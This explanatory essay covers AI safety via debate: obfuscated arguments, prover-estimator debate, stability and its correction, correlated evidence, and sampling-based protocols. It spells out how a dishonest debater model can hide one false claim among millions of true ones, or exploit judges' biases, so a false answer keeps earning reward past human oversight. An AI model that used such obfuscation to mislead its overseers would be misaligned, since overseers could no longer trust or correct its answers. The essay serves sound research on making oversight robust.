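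Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, because a primality test can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. But if he could always tell whether the first claim was false, he could factor RSA-2048. Each answer would halve the range that contains the smaller factor, and about 1,000 answers would identify it. Since he can't factor the number, he objects to one claim at random and Alice splits that range again. By the time the range is small enough for the judge to search, it almost certainly contains no factor.

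In a second debate, Alice argues correctly that the number is composite. She gives the result of the primality test and a proof that the test is reliable, which consists of a lemma and a step from the lemma to the test's correctness. Bob answers that he doesn't know which step is wrong but that one of them must be. This is the same reply he gave honestly in the first debate.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the two arguments look different. Alice might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. The judge could then count Bob's failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof, but would learn very little from his failure to find a factor. Judges could also learn to reject arguments like the factoring one. But other cases are less clear, and mathematicians have sometimes believed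 incorrect proofs for years.

### Hiding one false claim among many

In formal logic, a debater can defend a false claim using one true claim and one false claim that look alike. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a proposition A that has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and claims both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"), which is false only when A is true and F is false. Because F is false, exactly one of her two claims is false. It is A ⇒ F if A is true, and A if A is false.

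In the next round, she picks two more propositions, B and C, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being true. She defends A with two claims:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

She defends A ⇒ F in the same way:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Each pair logically implies the claim it supports, so Bob can't object to the structure. Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each has a 25 per cent chance of being the false one:

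| A | Deciding proposition | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |

The same step works for any claim P. Alice picks a new proposition Q and claims Q ⇒ P and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P. If P is true, both claims are true. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, the first when Q is true and the second when Q is false. After d rounds, a false claim has been split into 2^d claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

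If F had been true and Alice had used this step from the first round, all 2^d claims would have been true. With d = 20, the judge would be comparing an argument with 1,048,576 true leaves to one with 1,048,575 true leaves and one false one. Even if Bob is certain that there is a false leaf, he can have less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it.

This requires propositions that Bob can't settle. If he guessed the false side correctly 90 per cent of the time at every split, he would reach the false leaf in about 12 per cent of debates. At 60 per cent, he would reach it in about one debate in 27,000. Therefore, only an expert with strong intuitions about each step could still be a serious threat to Alice.

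Barnes and colleagues had already described a way to spread an error through a count, much like the count of primes in the earlier debate example. Suppose both debaters know the true total but can count exactly only over short ranges and must estimate longer ones. Alice adds 1,000 to the total, estimates the count for each half, and divides the remaining discrepancy equally between them. On average, each half is then 500 too high. After 20 such splits, the average excess is about 0.001, so nearly all the short ranges have the correct count. Bob knows that the total is wrong, but his estimates are too rough for him to know which half to attack.

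### Which arguments one can still trust

Barnes and Christiano conclude that one may be able to trust an argument only if choosing branches at random would find a flaw when the argument is wrong. The argument must be either small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. If an argument has 50 leaves and one is false, 300 random descents will find the false leaf more than 99 per cent of the time. If an argument has a million leaves but fails only when at least a tenth of them are false, 50 descents will find a false leaf in a failed argument more than 99 per cent of the time.

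They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either sort of argument. An expert can often be rightly 90 per cent confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

This weakens Christiano's case for debate over amplification, which relied on Bob's ability to steer the descent through the tree. Bob reaches the false leaf of an obfuscated argument no more often than a random descent does, so Alice's false answer keeps earning reward even if the judge is right about every leaf.

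Barnes and Christiano also described the loss in terms of complexity classes. They had hoped that debate would work for all of NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long. They obtained only MA (Merlin-Arthur) with debaters limited to polynomial time. In MA, Merlin supplies a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using coin flips. Arthur must accept some proof with high probability if the answer is "yes" and reject every proof with high probability if it is "no".

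Cross-examination raised the hope that debate could reach NEXP. The PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues covers computations whose intermediate states are short enough to appear in the debate. With cross-examination, Bob can ask a saved copy of Alice about single bits of a state that is too long to write out, and consistent answers commit her to the entire computation. But both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

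The step down to MA is easiest to see when every part of an argument must be true. If Bob has no idea where the flaw is, a random choice of branch can replace him, which leaves Alice's proof and a randomised check. Barnes told Filan that the equivalent is less clear when some parts of an argument are alternatives, and that the team was still not sure all the proofs were right.

### The same problem in amplification

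Amplification depends on how someone splits the question, not on whether an opponent finds a flaw. In the comments on *Debate update*, one of its authors wrote that amplification's counterpart to an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer.

Suppose a policy has learned from many projects to recognise tunnelling estimates that are too low. The person splitting the question asks about soil layers, groundwater and wear on the drilling machine. These are sensible questions, but what the policy has learned doesn't help it answer them, and one of its plausible replies is wrong. The person combines the replies into an inaccurate estimate, which the policy then learns to give. The policy might have done better if it had answered the whole question directly.

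According to the same comment, telling such a tree from a good decomposition with a correct answer sometimes requires unpacking the entire tree. Nearly all of the individual answers may be right, so someone spot-checking the tree faces the same difficulty as the judge in a debate. To avoid the error, the policy would need to say that it can't answer the sub-question, or the person would need to find a split that uses what the policy knows.

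### Two objections and a proposed alternative

One commenter suggested that an honest Bob who suspects Alice's argument is obfuscated should start a debate about whether it is. The reply called this the obvious next step, but warned that Bob's reasons might be hard to defend. After solving many physics problems, he may simply feel that Alice's approach will get messy and that another would be cleaner. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might distrust an argument that avoided energy, since energy arguments are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which strategies were reasonable. Bob's suspicion is of little use to a judge who can't see why the argument is suspicious.

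Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their arguments in full before the debate, in language the judge can understand. They would then quote short passages from each other's texts, and the honest side could point to a contradiction or an unsupported statement. The reply said that this works and is close to how the team would run debates in practice. But it limits debate to arguments that the debaters have time to write out in full, which is the same restriction to MA as before.

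Barnes and Christiano point to another approach, learning the prior, for knowledge that comes from patterns in data. Barnes, who also calls it imitative generalization, explained it to Filan using the task of labelling dog breeds. If every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, an ordinary model may learn to recognise snow and fail on a husky on grass. Learning the prior searches instead for written instructions. People who know little about breeds rate how plausible the instructions are and use them to label the training photographs. "Label it a husky if there is snow" may produce the right labels, but people will find it less plausible than a description of the dog. The best instructions are plausible and also produce the right labels. People then use them to label new photographs, and a model learns to imitate those labels.

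Debaters could use such instructions when their dispute is about experience. If the instructions included a reliable rule about when energy arguments work better than arguments from forces, Bob could cite the rule instead of defending a feeling, and the judge would not have to check it against thousands of old problems.

In 2021, Barnes said nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work. A large model may have learned far too much to write down in a form that people can use. The search might also return an instruction to copy a neural network's answers, which would fit the training data perfectly but leave people trusting the network as before.

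### How strong the evidence is

Barnes and Christiano base their claim on argument trees for false answers to three problems, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They say that, as far as they can tell, they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They do not report how often these arguments won or how often judges mistook them for honest ones. The clearest support is their finding that there seemed to be no easy way to locate the flaws without checking every node.

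That finding depends on who looked for the errors. A commenter noticed that the honest debater in the ball problem had given the probabilities expected from someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. An obfuscated argument should produce those probabilities, but a debater who had missed a findable flaw might give them too. Asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied "Not systematically" and said she would welcome such experiments. She later told Filan that the team had "eyeballed" the arguments and that the result was "really not very solid". She also thought a negative result with people might not be very convincing, since people rarely practise making obfuscated arguments and models trained on debate could become very good at it.

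Later experiments tested whether debate helps human judges, but in settings where flaws may be easier to find. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, most of them experienced debaters, argued about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 human debates, compared with 74 per cent when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

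Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. However, their debates used free text and let judges question the debaters and both sides quote evidence. The stories averaged about 6,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), so an honest debater could read everything relevant to the answer and quote the decisive passage. Barnes and Christiano would expect debate to work for arguments this small.

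Most of the judges' mistakes had other causes. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38 per cent the judge had overlooked a clear argument. Only 4 per cent, or about one debate, were hard to follow even for an attentive judge. But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

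*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. Their accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the p-value was 1.0, so this comparison gives no statistical support that the benefit transferred. Neither comparison shows whether the remaining errors came from arguments whose flaws nobody could locate.

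Accuracy alone is a poor way to detect the problem, because a judge may reject a false answer for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight studies measure whether judges reach the right verdict, with far less attention to whether they identify the actual mistake. They provide five datasets of long solutions in which experts have either confirmed the reasoning or marked specific errors. With these, an experimenter can check whether Bob found the real flaw or persuaded the judge with a false objection. Testing for obfuscation directly would also require arguments written to hide their flaws, and independent experts who tried to find them.

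*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still describes the problem of obfuscated arguments as an area of active research. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls it a major obstacle for earlier theory and credits later progress to prover-estimator debate, a protocol that avoids such arguments when a question has a sufficiently stable decomposition.

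## Theory of prover-estimator debate: winning without finding the error

Recursive debate fails on obfuscated arguments because Bob has to find a flaw that neither side can locate. Theorists have tried making Alice write out her whole argument so that Bob can check every step. They have also tried changing the scoring so that Bob can win by giving sensible odds on where the flaw might be.

### Writing out the whole argument

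In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of her work in a form a person could check. Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier steps it depends on, and decides the debate on that step alone. If solving the problem takes T steps of computation, the honest side needs roughly T log T to win, however much computing power the dishonest side has. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

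A flaw can't stay hidden here because Bob can go through all T steps himself. This assumes that both debaters can predict what a person would say about any step.

The drawback is that the full argument has to exist. The transit tree has 9.8 million leaves, so at 100 words a leaf, Alice would have to write almost a billion words and Bob would have to check them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post by the same team, describes a worse case. A model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, and a justification that people could check might be as long as the data, in which case the theorem would still hold but the debate would be too long for anyone to run.

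Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover questions on which people disagree. In their example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she gives a 75 per cent probability that a person would find a clear flaw in one of them. If Bob objects, human raters judge that study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

This version requires the final answer to be insensitive to small changes in the individual judgements. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than ε, the final probability may shift by at most Kε. An average over a population meets this condition with a small K, but a question about whether the number of "yes" answers is odd doesn't, because one changed answer flips the result. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on T, but it grows with K² and can be large. With K = 1 and the constants in the published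 protocol, the judge would draw about 20 million samples at the disputed step. Those constants come from a proof and are probably far larger than necessary.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running Bob after training. No person takes part at that stage, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. This gives more protection in unchecked branches than a policy answering alone does, but only when the argument is short enough to write out.

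Recursion would shorten the argument if either debater could tell which step is wrong. Suppose Alice's work has 1,000 steps that only a model can judge, and each unfolds into 1,000 steps that a person can judge, for a million steps in the full version. If Bob picks one of the first 1,000 and Alice unfolds only that one, she writes 2,000 steps. But if neither can tell which of the first 1,000 is wrong, Bob has to ask Alice to unfold them all, which recreates the obfuscated argument.

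*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer her own sub-questions. In the factoring debate, he could multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. He knows the answer, so he can expose a bluff. For some kinds of problem, however, producing an example with a known answer is too hard. A commenter also objected that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know". The team conceded in reply that it did not know how to make the idea work.

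### How the protocol works

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. In the version of July 2026, which corrects the original preprint, a debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the top question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw using Bob's probability produces a provisional answer. Alice earns a small starting reward if it matches hers.
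2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from these new probabilities gives each sub-claim a provisional answer, and the aggregator combines them into an answer for the parent. Alice gains if the result departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it departs in the other direction.
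5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. After d rounds of splitting, a person judges the last claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that judgement and whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow from each level to the next by a factor of ρ, the stability of the decomposition. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the starting reward is 1/256, the three rounds of splitting have stakes of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the leaf has a stake of 1.

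These stakes punish Bob for lying about a correct answer. Suppose the answer is "yes", Alice says so, and Bob gives it a probability of zero. Alice misses the starting reward. But if Bob then gives accurate probabilities for the sub-claims, they completely contradict his first probability, and Alice gains the full 1/64.

To stay consistent instead, he has to misstate the probability of at least one sub-claim by 1/4 or more, since ρ is 4. Alice picks that sub-claim. To remain consistent, he must be off by at least 1/16 in the next round and at least 1/64 in the round after that. A person then judges the leaf, and Alice gains at least 1/64 of the full stake. So Bob loses at least 1/64 by lying, whether he corrects himself early or late, while he would have lost 1/256 by telling the truth at the start.

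### A flaw that neither side can find

Now suppose Alice's answer is false. She defends it with ten sub-claims, which must all be true for her argument to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to choose one to dispute, and he picks a true one nine times out of ten.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives each of Alice's ten sub-claims a 90 per cent chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his view that her answer is wrong. Alice picks one sub-claim to pursue. It is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/10. If she splits it into ten parts in the same way, Bob spreads his 10 per cent doubt over them and gives each a 99 per cent chance of being true. He is then off by about 1/100 on whichever part she picks. With q sub-claims at each level, the typical error is 1/q at the first level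 and 1/q² at the second.

Small errors would not protect Bob by themselves, because the stakes rise on the way down. He is also safe because Alice doesn't know the direction of his error. If she always says that his 90 per cent is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains a tenth of the stake each time. In the remaining case the sub-claim is false, and she loses nine tenths of the stake. On average she gains

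0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover can't do better unless she knows more than Bob, the estimator, about where the flaw is. Her false answer therefore earns her almost nothing, even though the debate usually ends at a true leaf and nobody has learned where the mistake is.

Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a code change that puts all of a task's logic into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function contains bugs without being able to say where, and the person who wrote it may not know either.

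Bob does need to know what Alice knows. If she is certain the third sub-claim is true, she can pick it, say 90 per cent is too low, and collect a reward every time. When a commenter asked about hidden flaws, Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same rules of thumb, as when both are copies of one model. He thought letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context would help keep them equal. He expected that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she will find arguments Bob can't defend against.

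### What the theorems guarantee

An honest Alice can win only if the question has a decomposition that meets two conditions. First, Alice must have a strategy that correctly answers the top question and every question below it. The tunnelling example fails this condition because the policy can't answer the questions about soil and groundwater.

The second condition is that the decomposition is ρ-stable. This means that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the parent's answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. For four true sub-claims that must all hold, ρ is 4, because any one error makes the parent's answer wrong and the four errors may never occur together. For a majority vote over three true sub-claims, ρ is 1.5, because the parent's answer is wrong only when at least two sub-answers are wrong at once.

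The completeness theorem guarantees that if both conditions hold, an honest Alice earns on average at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob, however powerful. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/4⁴ = 1/256, the starting reward in the earlier example. The soundness theorem sets a limit on a dishonest Alice. For each strategy she might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below

a/ρ^(d+1) + η,

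where a is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

The honest reward falls quickly with depth unless the argument is robust:

| Decomposition | ρ | Levels | Leaves | Honest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four parts, all must be true | 4 | 3 | 64 | 1/256 |
| Two parts, both must be true | 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in 2.1 million |
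| Three true parts, majority decides | 1.5 | 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 1 in 5,000 |

When every part must be true, ρ equals the number of parts, and the protocol offers no real saving over opening leaves at random. The majority tree has more than 3,000 times as many leaves as the binary tree but gives a reward about 400 times larger. These figures are consistent with Barnes and Christiano's earlier conclusion that we may be able to trust an argument only if it is small or robust.

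Soundness requires neither condition. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for the protocol to be useful but not for it to be safe. If a question has no suitable decomposition, Alice's average reward should fall below a known level, which would warn the developers that training had failed. But the warning depends on Bob playing close to his best reply. If training produces a weak Bob, a lying Alice could reach the expected reward, and the developers would get no warning.

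The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Suppose both conditions hold for every question, the honest reward is 1/256, and Bob always plays his best reply. A strategy that is wrong on a share w of the questions earns at most (1 − w)/256 + η, so the theorem rules it out as Alice's best choice only if w is greater than 256η. To guarantee that Alice's best strategy is wrong on less than 1 per cent of questions, η has to be below about 0.00004.

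Even then, if one training question in 200 concerns tunnelling, a policy that gets every tunnelling question wrong and every other question right is still within the limit. The theorem limits how often Alice can be wrong overall, but doesn't guarantee that she is right on any particular branch.

### The cost of Bob's strategy

In the proof, Bob starts with rough probabilities for the sub-claims. If Alice could exploit some pattern in his errors, he adjusts his probabilities to remove it. He repeats this until Alice could gain only a small amount from any remaining pattern. Bob detects these patterns by using Alice's strategy, so the computation he needs depends on hers.

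The resulting strategy has a size of at most about

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits and the formula leaves out a constant factor. The exponential term arises because Bob keeps a separate probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false sub-claims. For q = 5 it is 32,768, for q = 10 it is about a billion, and for q = 20 it is about 10¹⁸. The accuracy requirement adds another large factor. With η = 0.00004, 1/η² is about 600 million, and halving the permitted share of wrong answers multiplies the cost by four.

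This is an upper limit, so a cleverer Bob might need much less. But it conflicts with gathering many pieces of evidence under one claim, which is a natural way to make an argument robust. A vote over 99 published papers would have about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations. The theory keeps q small and fixed, even as the questions get longer.

Nobody can carry out the construction in the proof, because each adjustment compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, and finding those can take exponential computing power. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't show whether training would produce him.

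Training would also have to follow the order of play that the theorem assumes, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply (a Stackelberg game). The preprint recommends several training updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so that Alice always learns against a Bob who has adapted to her current strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* criticises both this dependence on Alice's strategy and the average-case guarantee, and proposes a sampling-based protocol that avoids them.

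### The correction to the definition of stability

The main theorem of the 2025 preprint had an error in its definition of stability. The definition used conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities Bob gives each sub-claim after learning the provisional answers to the earlier ones. It measured how much the parent's answer could change if Bob's error was below ε at every sub-claim, whatever the earlier answers were. The revised definition uses marginal probabilities, which are Bob's probabilities for each sub-claim averaged over the possible answers to the others.

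The two definitions give different results when Bob's errors are correlated. Suppose 99 sub-claims are all true, and the parent claim is true if most of them are. Bob gives a 90 per cent chance that all the sub-claims are true and a 10 per cent chance that all are false. His probability for the parent is then 90 per cent, so he is off by 10 percentage points on the parent and on each sub-claim.

The old theorem used a ρ of ½, so it assumed that Bob could be off by 10 points on the parent only if he was off by at least 20 points somewhere below it. That is true of his conditional probabilities, because once the first provisional answer comes out false, he gives every other sub-claim a probability of zero. But the first answer comes out false in only one debate in ten, so the error Alice finds is 10 points on average, no larger than the error at the parent.

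With marginal probabilities, ρ can't be below 1 for any aggregator whose answer can change, because Bob can always make the sub-answers fail together. Errors therefore don't shrink as they move up the tree, although the old definition suggested they could. The revised protocol compensates by tying the growth of the stakes to ρ. Bob can still win by giving sensible odds, but any estimate of the honest reward based on ρ = ½ is obsolete.

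### Barnes's objection

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. She also found the preprint's original title, which referred to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

She thought the problem might be manageable if obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate without ever seeing paired texts and can't justify its translations.

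Alternatively, a protocol might distinguish arguments by whether the debaters could locate any flaws in them. This would make some large and fragile arguments trustworthy. A mathematician who understands a proof can often tell quickly which lemma would be at fault if the proof were wrong, even though the proof depends on every lemma being true. Prover-estimator debate does not make this distinction, and it gives little reward to any argument that lacks a stable decomposition, including a correct proof.

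Irving replied that he hoped for more experiments in which people debate each other, and for datasets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments, because he thought later studies had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with the material, and a test of whether they reach the right answer very reliably. She thought that beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin was too low a standard.

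Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case sketch, asked her whether she had already thought of obfuscated arguments as a problem only for completeness, or whether she doubted that the Bob in the soundness proof was efficient enough to matter. He said that people who had not already thought of the problem that way might reasonably change their minds. She answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. One can get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but it is difficult to do so without also rejecting honest arguments. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

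The two sides disagree more about how much the mathematics achieves than about the mathematics itself. Soundness is valuable for unchecked branches because it removes the reward that obfuscated arguments earned in ordinary debate. But where honest answers have no stable decomposition, honesty may earn no more reward than lying, in which case training would do little to favour it.

Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters, but not the judge, would see the book's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural. Pfau thought it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in such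 a case.

### Correlated evidence

The 2025 preprint offered one general way to achieve stability, which was to replace each human judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence, so that a few errors could not change the outcome. But it also acknowledged that asking the judges more questions cannot establish that the evidence is independent.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post of August 2026, works out what happens when pieces of evidence are not independent. It presents its argument, which nobody who works on debate had checked, as a formal treatment of a known open problem. Suppose a majority vote over 101 earlier tram projects supports a cost estimate, but all the figures come from one database, which has a 10 per cent chance of being unusable. The majority is then wrong 10 per cent of the time, however many projects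 are added. Checking each project separately does not reveal the link, just as checking safety results separately does not reveal an assumption they share.

Even with a correlation of only 0.01 between any two pieces of evidence, each wrong 10 per cent of the time, the post's method gives a worst-case failure rate of about 0.6 per cent for a very large vote. A milder blind spot can make the vote fail more often than one that makes everything fail together, which the post calls the worst case. For example, if a hidden fault occurs 20 per cent of the time and makes each piece of evidence wrong slightly more than half the time, each piece still has an error rate of about 10 per cent, but a majority vote over many pieces fails almost 20 per cent of the time.

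The objection does not undermine stability under the revised definition, which already allows Bob's errors to be linked in the most damaging way. For a large majority vote in which every sub-claim is true, ρ is almost 2, so error rates of 10 per cent on the sub-claims can produce an error rate of almost 20 per cent on the claim above them, the same figure as for the milder blind spot. The revised completeness theorem includes this damage in the stakes and does not need the errors to be independent.

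The objection still casts doubt on whether the vote is a good guide to the truth. The theorems treat the human judgement at each leaf as correct and assume that the aggregator gives the right answer when the sub-answers are right. If judges accept all 101 projects because they make the same mistake as the database, the vote supports a false estimate, and Alice earns the full honest reward for the error. A random spot-check by the same judges would also miss it.

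Another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised a similar problem. If people always find claims with a positive tone more probable, Alice can exploit this, because she writes the sub-claims and chooses which one to pursue. Bob loses if he disagrees with the biased judge, and if he predicts the bias, he may contradict his own earlier estimates. Irving called this a big issue and pointed out that such a bias could make the answer wrong even if someone worked through the entire tree without debate's shortcuts.

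The August post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and refusing to trust a vote when the worst-case failure rate is too high. This would catch evidence that has often failed together before, but not a shared fault that hasn't appeared yet. Alice could also build up a clean record before exploiting such a fault. Another option is to debate whether the evidence is independent, but the evidence in that debate might also share a source.

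## Theory of sampling in debate: when random checking is enough, and a proof of its limit

Barnes and Christiano suspected that people can trust an argument only if opening its branches at random would expose a flaw. In October 2026, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen built a debate protocol on the same idea in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their protocol, Bob picks branches at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of Alice's argument. He doesn't need to know which of her claims is false, so he can use this strategy even against an obfuscated argument. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no other way of checking needs far fewer human judgements.

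### How a debate runs

Before the debate, the two sides agree on an aggregator, the number of levels d, and a limit ρ on how sensitive each step of Alice's argument may be to errors. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the top question.
2. She splits it into sub-claims and states whether each one is true. If the aggregator doesn't turn these sub-answers into her answer to the parent, she loses.
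3. Bob calculates how sensitive the parent's answer is to errors in the sub-answers. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws a sub-claim at random, using weights from the same calculation. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for that sub-claim.
5. After d levels, a person judges the last claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the judgement.

Alice has to answer every sub-claim before Bob draws one, so she can't move an error out of his way.

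The aggregator may also reject a split if people can't easily verify that the sub-answers would settle the parent question. Alice loses if she proposes such a split. This excludes some correct arguments, but the protocol can still be useful if the aggregator accepts most of the obviously valid ones.

### Fractional block sensitivity

A sensitive block is a set of sub-answers that would change the parent's answer if all of them were flipped. When every sub-claim has to be true, each sub-answer is a sensitive block by itself. In a vote, a block has to be large enough to overturn the majority.

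Fractional block sensitivity measures how thinly Alice could spread a fatal error over her sub-answers. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B, such that the blocks containing any one sub-answer i have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this rule allows:

max Σ_B w_B, subject to w_B ≥ 0 and Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every i.

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear. If the maximum is ρ, Alice can pick each block B with probability w_B/ρ and get exactly the sub-answers in it wrong. Her answer to the parent is then always wrong, but each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ. So when ρ is high, she can hide a fatal error well.

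Bob solves the matching problem, called the dual. He gives each sub-answer a weight t_i so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible:

min Σ_i t_i, subject to t_i ≥ 0 and Σ_{i∈B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

A standard theorem guarantees that the two programs have the same optimal value. Bob draws each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight.

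Suppose a cost estimate for a tram line holds if the route length is correct and at least two of three earlier projects support the price per kilometre. Alice claims that all four sub-claims are true. A wrong route length would overturn the estimate, and so would errors about any two projects. Bob's best weights are 1 for the route length and ½ for each project. These add up to 2.5, so he draws the route length 40 per cent of the time and each project 20 per cent of the time. If Alice's errors overturn the estimate, he has at least a 40 per cent chance of drawing a false sub-claim. If he drew all four sub-claims equally often, he would have only a 25 per cent chance of catching an error in the route length alone.

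*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that fractional block sensitivity is the same quantity as the stability ρ used in prover-estimator debate. To find the worst error rate that stability must allow for in the parent's answer, one assigns each block a probability of being the set of wrong sub-answers. The blocks containing any one sub-answer can have a total probability of at most ε. Dividing everything by ε gives the first linear program. Stability refers to the true sub-answers, which Bob may not know. In the new protocol, he calculates ρ from the sub-answers Alice claims.

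### Ninety-nine papers

Suppose Alice defends a piece of social science written by an AI agent, and the dispute is whether one of its statistical assumptions is justified. The judges would accept the assumption if most of 99 published papers were correct and supported it. Each sub-claim is that one of these papers is correct and supports the assumption.

If Alice claims that 66 papers do, at least 17 of those sub-claims must be false before the majority is lost. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and ignores the 33 papers that Alice has conceded. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 4. If her conclusion is false, he draws a false sub-claim at least about 26 per cent of the time.

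If she claims support from only 50 papers, a single error overturns the majority, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If all 99 papers had to support the assumption, ρ would be 99.

The differences multiply with depth. The table assumes that Alice splits every claim in the same way for three levels, and that Bob's chance of catching a false answer in one debate is no better than the guaranteed 1/ρ³:

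| Alice's claim at each level | ρ | ρ³ | Debates for a 99 per cent chance of catching a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99, majority decides | about 4 | 64 | 293 |
| 50 of 99, majority decides | 50 | 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| 99 of 99, all must be true | 99 | 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

The first figure in the last column comes from solving (1 − 1/64)^m = 0.01 for m, and the others follow in the same way. Each of the three trees has 970,299 leaves. At ten minutes a leaf, judging 293 debates would take 49 hours, while opening every leaf would take about 18 years of nonstop work. When all 99 sub-claims must be true, opening every leaf takes less time than random debates, because random debates often return to the same leaf.

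In the first tree, the top answer can be false only if at least 17³ = 4,913 leaves are false, so a single flaw among a million leaves, which random checks would almost certainly miss, can't overturn it. With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice loses if she relies on a majority of 50 to 49, even if she is right.

### Why Bob catches a false answer

Suppose Alice is defending a false answer. Then at least one of her sub-answers is false, because correct sub-answers would have produced the correct parent answer. Correcting all of her false sub-answers would change the parent's answer, so together they form a sensitive block. Bob's weights on this block add up to at least 1, and all his weights add up to at most ρ, so he draws a false sub-answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

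If he does, Alice has to defend another false answer at the next level, and the same reasoning applies. Over d levels, the probability that she breaks a rule or ends up defending a false answer at a leaf is at least

(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d).

If the judge is right about the leaf, Alice loses.

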